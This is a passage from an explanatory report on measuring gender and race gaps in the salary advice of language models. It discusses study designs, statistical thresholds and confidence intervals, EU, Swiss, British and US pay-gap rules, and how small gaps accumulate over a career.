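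Three similar instructions are a limited test, and larger changes have had larger effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants affected the model's results about as much as the demographic cues did.

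*BiasLab* (2026) tests models with pairs of opposite statements, which helps separate a preference from a general tendency to agree. However, its results describe reactions to statements, not decisions about candidates.

A gap that has the same direction under every prompt wording can still change with the next model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the race gap in OpenAI's models reversed between 2023 and 2024 and was no longer significant in 2026.

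### Adding a previous salary

Adding information to the prompt does not reliably reduce a gap, but adding a number can affect it strongly. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025; first released in 2024) tested this with 40 names that survey respondents had strongly associated with Black or White men or women. The study ran each of 42 prompts 100 times per name. Its main model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now of historical interest.

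In the hiring prompts, an employer asked what initial salary to offer. The shortest version gave only the job and the candidate's name. A longer version added the candidate's age and three years of experience, and the longest also gave a previous salary, such as $128,000 for a lawyer. The table shows the gaps calculated from the published means, with men as the reference group. A negative gap favours women.

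| Job | Name and job only | With age and experience | With previous salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | 0.9% | 0.9% | −0.5% |
| Software developer | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.1% |
| Lawyer | 4.4% | 7.4% | −0.5% |

Without a previous salary, the average offer was $83,218 for male lawyers and $79,580 for female lawyers. With one, it was $128,990 for men and $129,595 for women. Age and experience widened the lawyers' gap, while the previous salary reduced it from $3,638 in favor of men to $605 in favor of women.

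The reversal is less certain than the original gap. Salinas and colleagues calculated narrow confidence intervals from all the answers, but they used only 20 names of each gender. The lawyers' gap of $3,638 would remain significant unless the average salaries for names of the same gender had a standard deviation of about $5,700 or more. The reversed gap of $605 would stop being significant at a standard deviation of about $950.

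The previous salary worked as an anchor, with most average offers within 5% of it. Giving the model a previous salary is therefore a doubtful remedy for bias. The researchers gave men and women the same previous salary, but if women earned less in their previous jobs, a model that stays close to the anchor will carry that difference into the new offer.

### Forty-eight analyses of the same salaries

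A gap can also depend on choices made after the model has answered, such as how to treat extreme salaries. A specification check repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. Keita and colleagues varied four choices:

- They kept all usable salaries, left out those they had recovered by rereading unclear answers in the senior role, or left out that role's answers given as a range.
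- They set no upper limit on salaries, or a limit of $1 million, $500,000 or $250,000.
- They used an ordinary mean or one that trims the extremes.
- They averaged over racial groups for each résumé, or treated each pair of male and female versions separately.

This makes 48 analyses (3 × 4 × 2 × 2). The gap favoured the male versions in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715. One role was a recruiter under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and the other was a senior expert with fairness training. The gap also favoured the male versions within each of the six racial or ethnic groups in every combination, which makes 60 gaps. All 60 still favoured the male versions in all 48 analyses.

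The size of the gap was less stable. Excluding résumés with any salary above $250,000 reduced Llama's gap in the senior role from $2,715 to $963, so a small number of very high salaries had produced most of it. The smaller gap was still significant.

This is strong evidence that the direction of the gap does not depend on how the researchers processed the answers. But the 48 analyses reuse the same salaries, so their agreement should not count as 48 replications. The 60 gaps are not independent either, because all six groups received the same gendered descriptions. If those descriptions caused the gap, it would appear in every group and every analysis.

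### Names or descriptions

The gap could come from the names and pronouns or from the gendered descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" and "analytical" for men and "empathetic" and "supportive" for women. To separate these possible causes, Keita and colleagues drew 300 of their 2,484 résumés at random and made four versions of each, for both Black and White candidates. Two were the original male and female versions. The third combined a man's name and pronouns with the female description, and the fourth combined a woman's name and pronouns with the male description.

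Let S(name, description) be the average salary for one combination, with M for male and F for female. The effect of the name and pronouns is the average difference between M and F names with the description held fixed:

name effect = ½[S(M,M) − S(F,M)] + ½[S(M,F) − S(F,F)]

The effect of the description is the corresponding difference with the name held fixed:

description effect = ½[S(M,M) − S(M,F)] + ½[S(F,M) − S(F,F)]

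The two effects add up to S(M,M) − S(F,F), the gap between the original versions. The table gives results for four models, because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. Positive figures favour men or male descriptions, and an asterisk marks a name effect that was not significant after correction. All the description effects were significant.

| Model and role | Name and pronouns | Description | Total gap |
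|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | −$329* | $824 | $495 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary | $1,208 | $842 | $2,050 |
| Llama, ordinary | $1,171 | $2,059 | $3,230 |
| Mistral, ordinary | $911 | $1,904 | $2,815 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −$152* | $1,182 | $1,030 |
| DeepSeek, senior | $403* | $1,337 | $1,739 |
| Llama, senior | $1,731 | $1,463 | $3,193 |
| Mistral, senior | $368* | $2,245 | $2,613 |

For the ordinary recruiter, three of the four models recommended higher salaries for a man's name and pronouns when the descriptions were identical. In the senior role, only Llama clearly did. Where the name effect was significant, it made up between 32% and 59% of the total gap, though 300 résumés are too few to estimate these shares precisely. Removing names from applications would therefore leave much of the gap, and for GPT-4o-mini possibly all of it.

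The description effect is also harder to interpret than the name effect. Some male versions described the candidate as a "board committee chair", while some female versions had "team lead", and an employer could reasonably pay a committee chair more. This difference in roles does not explain everything, because in the main study the gap remained positive in all ten combinations when both versions had the phrase "business leader", though it was significant in only six. Those pairs still differed in their other adjectives.

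### From eight résumés to 300

For GPT-4o-mini, Keita and colleagues estimated in the earlier experiment that a man's name and pronouns alone raised the salary by $63, with a 95% interval from −$563 to $729. This is not evidence of no effect. With only eight résumés, the interval is wide enough to include a preference for women of more than $500 and a preference for men of more than $700. Both are large compared with the whole gap in the main study, which was $899 for the ordinary recruiter.

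Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it was bootstrapped from only eight résumés. A t-interval would be nearly 30% wider and extend to about $900, so with eight résumés, one could hardly rule out that the name explained the entire gap.

With 300 résumés, the estimate for the ordinary recruiter was −$329, with an interval from −$690 to $20. The interval includes zero, so this still does not establish that GPT-4o-mini favours women's names. It does rule out, at the 95% level and for this set of prompts, a male advantage of more than about $20 from the name and pronouns. The two estimates have opposite signs but are consistent, since they are only about one standard error apart.

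The interval narrowed by only 45%, although the number of résumés rose almost fortyfold. The small experiment had collected 98 salaries for each of its eight résumés, or 784 in total, while the larger one planned to collect eight per résumé for each model and role. The small experiment had therefore already averaged out much of the noise between answers, but its result applied only to those eight candidates.

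### Whether a name effect counts as bias

These checks may show that a model recommends lower salaries for women's names because they sound younger, or for Black names because they sound poorer. Researchers disagree about whether to call this gender or race bias.

One view is that a pay gap caused by a name's rarity is still bias, because the applicant gets a lower offer whatever the model was responding to. Tonneau and colleagues take a similar position. They treat any remaining pay difference between groups as bias because their salary prompts state every legitimate reason for one.

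The other view is that such a gap does not show that gender or race drove the answer. Salinas and colleagues relate the disagreement to two concepts in US law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule harms one group more without a sound justification, even if it does not mention the group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that the diploma was relevant to the job.

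Salinas and colleagues regard their results as evidence of adverse impact, not disparate treatment, because they varied names rather than race itself. They accept that some people may consider particular differences justified. The legal scholars Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes reject the distinction for names, arguing that employment law should protect applicants called Lakisha or Jamal even if they are White, because employers may treat them as Black.

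A model can also infer a person's class from their apparent race. When Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 what to offer for a house, some of its answers explicitly assumed that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood than the Black seller. The model appears to have inferred the neighbourhood from the name. If that inference depended on the seller's apparent race, matching Black and White names on class associations could remove part of the racial effect that the auditor wants to measure.

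The two views therefore call for different audits. To measure the harm to applicants, the auditor should use names as often as they occur among real applicants, even if the groups' names then differ in age, class and rarity. To isolate gender or race, the auditor should match the names on those three characteristics or state the group explicitly. In the example with single-token names, the first audit would find a gap of 0.8% and the second would find none. Both results would be correct, but only the second audit tests whether the model responds to gender itself.

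## How large a gap has to be to matter

An audit can show that a model responds to gender without showing that the response is large enough to matter, because even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant with enough queries. Suppose a company sends a model two fixed prompts, identical except for the candidate's gender, 39,200 times each. The answers have a standard deviation of 5%, and the two averages differ by 0.1%, or $100 on a salary of $100,000. The standard error is 0.036%, so the gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.005. At the price Geiger and colleagues paid in 2024, all 78,400 queries would cost about $21.

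In a small audit, a gap large enough to matter can fail to reach significance. With five names per group and a standard deviation of 5% between the names' averages, the standard error of the gap is 3.2%. A gap of 5%, or $5,000, then has a p-value of 0.15 and a 95% interval from −2.3% to 12.3%. An auditor who looked only at significance would dismiss this gap but report the $100 one.

### Comparing the interval with a threshold

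The auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a gap would matter and comparing the whole confidence interval with that threshold. The table shows four invented results for a threshold of 2%. A positive gap means higher salaries for men.

| Result | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Significant? | What the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.4% | Yes | Only gaps larger than 2% |
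| Clearly below | 0.5% | −0.3% to 1.3% | No | Only gaps smaller than 2%, in either direction |
| Straddling | 2.2% | 1.0% to 3.4% | Yes | A gap in favour of men, on either side of 2% |
| Too wide to use | 1.0% | −4.9% to 6.9% | No | A gap above 2% in favour of either gender |

Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter. Two of the four results are significant, but only one of those is clearly above the threshold. The other two are not significant, but the true gap in one of them could be nearly 7%. The $100 gap above is significant even though it is clearly below 2%.

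The limits calculated earlier for the GPT-3.5 results of Nghiem and colleagues put any gaps in the blank cells for paralegals clearly below 2%, but the limits for rappers may be too wide to be useful.

If the interval is too wide, the audit needs more names. With a standard deviation of 5% between names, an audit with fewer than about 50 names per group cannot show that a gap is below 2%, because its interval is wider than the range from −2% to 2%. But if the interval includes the 2% threshold, more names may not settle whether the gap is above or below it. If the true gap is 2.2%, distinguishing it from 2% with 80% power would take about 9,800 names per group. In that case, it is better to publish the interval and accept that the gap is close to the threshold.

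### The EU's 5% trigger

Several regulators have set thresholds for gaps in human pay at close to 5%. The EU's figure comes from the European Parliament and Council's Pay Transparency Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/970* (2023). It requires employers with at least 100 workers to report the pay gap between women and men in each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. The first reports are due in June 2027 from employers with at least 150 workers, and by 2031 from those with 100 to 149.

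An employer has to carry out a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives if three conditions all hold:

- Average pay differs by at least 5% between women and men in any category of workers.
- The employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
- The employer has not corrected the unjustified difference within six months of reporting it.

A gap of 5% therefore starts an inquiry but does not establish discrimination. A separate article requires employers to correct any pay difference that gender-neutral criteria do not justify, even one below 5%. Public authorities may also exclude a company with an unjustified gap of more than 5% from bidding for contracts.

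The trigger requires no significance test or minimum number of workers, so chance alone can set it off. Suppose a category has ten women and ten men, whose salaries vary for reasons unrelated to gender, with a standard deviation of 10%. The standard error of the gap is 4.5%, so the averages will differ by 5% or more about 26% of the time. With 200 women and 200 men, a gap that large would almost never happen.

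Most EU countries have yet to put these rules into national law. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (18 September 2026) reported that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, more than three months after the deadline. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had partly done so, 13 countries were working on bills, and the other six, including Germany, had published no draft. The European Commission had not begun formal proceedings against any of the 22 late countries.

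### Swiss, British and American rules

Switzerland combines a size threshold with a significance test. The government's pay analysis tool, Logib, estimates the gap between women's and men's pay after accounting for differences such as education, experience and type of job. In checks on companies with public contracts, a company exceeds the 5% tolerance only if its gap is significantly above 5%. With a standard error of 3 percentage points and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate would have to reach about 10%. An estimate of 8% would therefore be within the tolerance, although an 8% difference in one category of workers would be large enough for the EU trigger.

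In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance on equal pay audits advises employers to investigate any difference of 5% or more, and differences of 3% or more if they form a pattern. The lower threshold for patterns makes statistical sense, because a 3% difference in one grade could easily be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation if women earn 3% less in most grades.

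In discrimination cases, American courts often judge a gap by how unlikely it is to arise by chance instead of by its size. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number would make random selection suspect. The case concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Of the 870 people summoned, 339 (39%) were Mexican American, compared with an expected 688, a difference of about 29 standard deviations. The court applied the same reasoning to teacher hiring later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

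Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003. The rule helps a court decide whether chance is a plausible explanation for a salary gap, but not whether the gap is large enough to matter. For example, the $100 gap above would exceed two standard deviations, but the $5,000 gap would not.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, is the closest law to this subject, but its audits do not measure salary gaps. They compare how often a tool selects people from each group or gives them an above-median score. The city's 2023 rules let the auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must justify the omission and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. If an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant"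 audit, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain why the auditor used it and how they obtained it.

The rules do not define "statistically significant" or set a ratio at which a tool fails. They let the auditor leave out a group based on its share of the data, which is a poor measure of whether the group is large enough to test. The auditor could leave out a group of 2,000 people in a pool of 150,000 applicants but would have to include a group of ten in a pool of 200.

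### Why 5% is generous for matched candidates

None of these rules was designed for salary figures from language models, and there is good reason not to copy the 5% threshold. It leaves room for differences that nobody has yet examined between workers in the same category, such as experience and performance, which can justify a difference in pay. The candidates in a salary audit have identical qualifications, so the audit only needs to allow for sampling noise, which the confidence interval already does.

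Many published gaps would fall below the thresholds used for human pay. In the ten combinations of model and recruiter role that Keita and colleagues tested, the gap was 1.0% to 2.7% of men's average pay, the measure the EU directive uses. All ten gaps favoured men, so they form a pattern, but none reaches the British figure of 3%. By contrast, the $15,915 gap that Born and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would exceed 5% of any average salary below about $318,000.

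Under the EU directive, a worker who has no real colleague to compare with can use other evidence of pay discrimination, including statistics or a comparison with how someone would be treated in a comparable situation. An audit of the model an employer used to set pay could conceivably count as such evidence in an individual claim, although the directive does not mention such audits.

### Pay gaps in labour statistics

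The gaps in audits look small next to those in official statistics. Nghiem and colleagues compared their results with US census data for 16 occupations. Women had higher median earnings than men in only three (dietitians, interior designers and paralegals). The absolute gender gap averaged 13.03% in the census data, compared with 0.14% to 1.01% for the models. Across the eight race-gender groups, the gap between the lowest median (Hispanic women) and the highest (Asian men) was 63%, compared with at most 5% in the models' mean salaries.

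The models did not reproduce the pattern of the real gaps either. Their gender gaps differed from the official ones by 12 to 13 percentage points on average, compared with 13.03 points for a model that recommended equal salaries in every occupation.

Official figures compare different people, who may also differ in experience, specialism and employer, so they do not establish that the models are 13 times fairer than employers. The same limitation applies to the EU figures. Women there earned 11.1% less per hour than men on average in 2024, according to Euractiv, with national gaps from 18.8% in Estonia to −0.8% in Luxembourg. The human equivalent of an audit's gap would be the difference between employers' offers to matched applicants, which could be far smaller than 13%.

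### Salaries in 1.5 million invented profiles

Some models seem to ignore gender when they make up a worker's salary. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The models wrote more than 1.5 million, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and biography.

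For occupations with official pay figures for both genders, the median gap in real earnings was $7,592 in favour of men. The median gap in the salaries generated by three of the four models was zero. For Gemini, the fourth model, the paper's text reports a median of $750, but a figure caption lists zero for all four. Male software developers in the United States earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three models gave invented men and women in that job identical salaries. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models largely base salary on occupation.

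A median gap of zero across occupations is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. The models assigned each person's gender, so the men and women were not matched. Depending on the model, only 11 to 24 occupations had both men and women to compare, and in the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same gender. The median can also be zero when many occupations have gaps, and rounding can hide a difference in means, as it did in the ChatGPT audit by Geiger and colleagues.

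The tasks also differ. A model that generates a fictional nurse may just give a typical nurse's salary. When a user asks how much salary to request, the model also has to choose how ambitious the request should be, and gender could influence that choice. The results therefore don't contradict those of Born and colleagues, who found gaps in advice on job negotiations.

### Gender compared with other details in the prompt

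Another way to judge a gap is to compare it with the effect of other changes to the same prompt. Geiger and colleagues also varied the candidate's university and degree subject, so their audit allows this comparison. The ranges in the table cover the four versions of ChatGPT they tested.

| Change in the prompt | Change in mean recommended salary |
|---|---|
| "He" instead of "she", when the employee asks | $783 to $1,324 |
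| A degree from Hogwarts instead of no named university | −$6 to $2,502 |
| A degree from Harvard, MIT, Stanford or Princeton instead of no named university | $4,241 to $8,090 |
| Computer science instead of history | $13,439 to $27,922 |
| The employee asks instead of the hiring manager | $4,321 to $22,907 |

The advice also varied greatly between ChatGPT versions. GPT-4o advised employees to ask for at least $12,000 more than GPT-4 Turbo did. For someone who wants useful advice, these inconsistencies are a bigger problem than the gender gap, which is about as large as the increase in suggested salary for attending a fictional school of magic.

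That comparison shows that gender contributed little to the recommendations, not that its contribution was acceptable. An employer may have good reasons to pay a computer scientist more than a historian for a technical job, but a candidate's pronouns are not a good reason for a difference in pay. A $1,000 effect of pronouns can therefore be objectionable even when a $20,000 effect of degree subject is not.

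### What 1% costs over ten years

A small percentage adds up because a starting salary affects later pay. Suppose a man starts on $100,000 and an equally qualified woman, following a model's advice, starts on $99,000. If both get the same percentage raise every year, the gap remains 1% but grows in dollars. With annual raises of g, the total loss over T years is

loss = gap × starting salary × ((1 + g)^T − 1)/g

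The table gives the loss over ten years on a starting salary of $100,000, before tax and without interest.

| Gap | No raises | Raises of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $5,732 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,464 |
| 3% | $30,000 | $34,392 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $57,319 |

These figures assume that the full difference between the two salary requests reaches the contract. If only half of it does, the losses halve, and if the employer would have paid everyone $100,000 regardless, there is no loss. Salary audits measure what a model recommends, so they cannot show how much of the difference reaches actual pay.

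A loss can also lower someone's pay at the next job if the new employer bases its offer on previous pay. The EU directive would limit this by forbidding employers to ask applicants about their pay history.

Some people can lose more than the average gap. If a model recommends only multiples of $5,000, an average gap of $1,000 could mean that one woman in five receives a figure $5,000 lower than a man would, while the other four lose nothing. With 3% annual raises, the woman who receives the lower figure would lose about $57,000 over ten years.

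### Whether to tolerate any gap

There is a strong case that any systematic gap matters. Nghiem and colleagues describe the mere presence of gaps in their results as alarming, even though most are small, because a deployed model can spread inequality. If 100,000 women each earned $1,000 a year less because of a model's advice, they would lose $100 million a year in total. Random variation between answers may make a larger difference to any one person, but it raises some salaries and lowers others, so it tends to cancel out across a group, while a gap that always favours men does not.

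An applicant who faces one biased employer can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if many employers use the same model, or different models with the same bias. In a study by Van der Linden and colleagues, three of the four models tended to assign workers the same demographic characteristics, a similar problem that they call "algorithmic monoculture".

The reasons for allowing a tolerance are mostly practical. True gaps are rarely exactly zero, so if any gap counts as a failure, almost every model will fail a large enough audit. Developers also have limited time, and reducing a $100 gap may help users less than fixing a $12,000 difference between two versions of the same product.

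Auditors also cannot use names to verify that a gap is within a very small tolerance. The equivalence test in the earlier example needed about 430 names per group for a tolerance of 1%. It would need about 1,700 for a tolerance of 0.5% and about 43,000 for 0.1%, far more than the number of distinctive first names in most groups. Prompts that state the candidate's gender avoid this limit, but their results may not apply to candidates who reveal their gender only through a name.

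Some tolerance is therefore hard to avoid, but it should be well below 5% when the candidates are identical and many people use the model. Choosing 1% is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and an auditor can defend it with a calculation like the one above. Whatever the tolerance, the model should pass only if the whole confidence interval lies within it.
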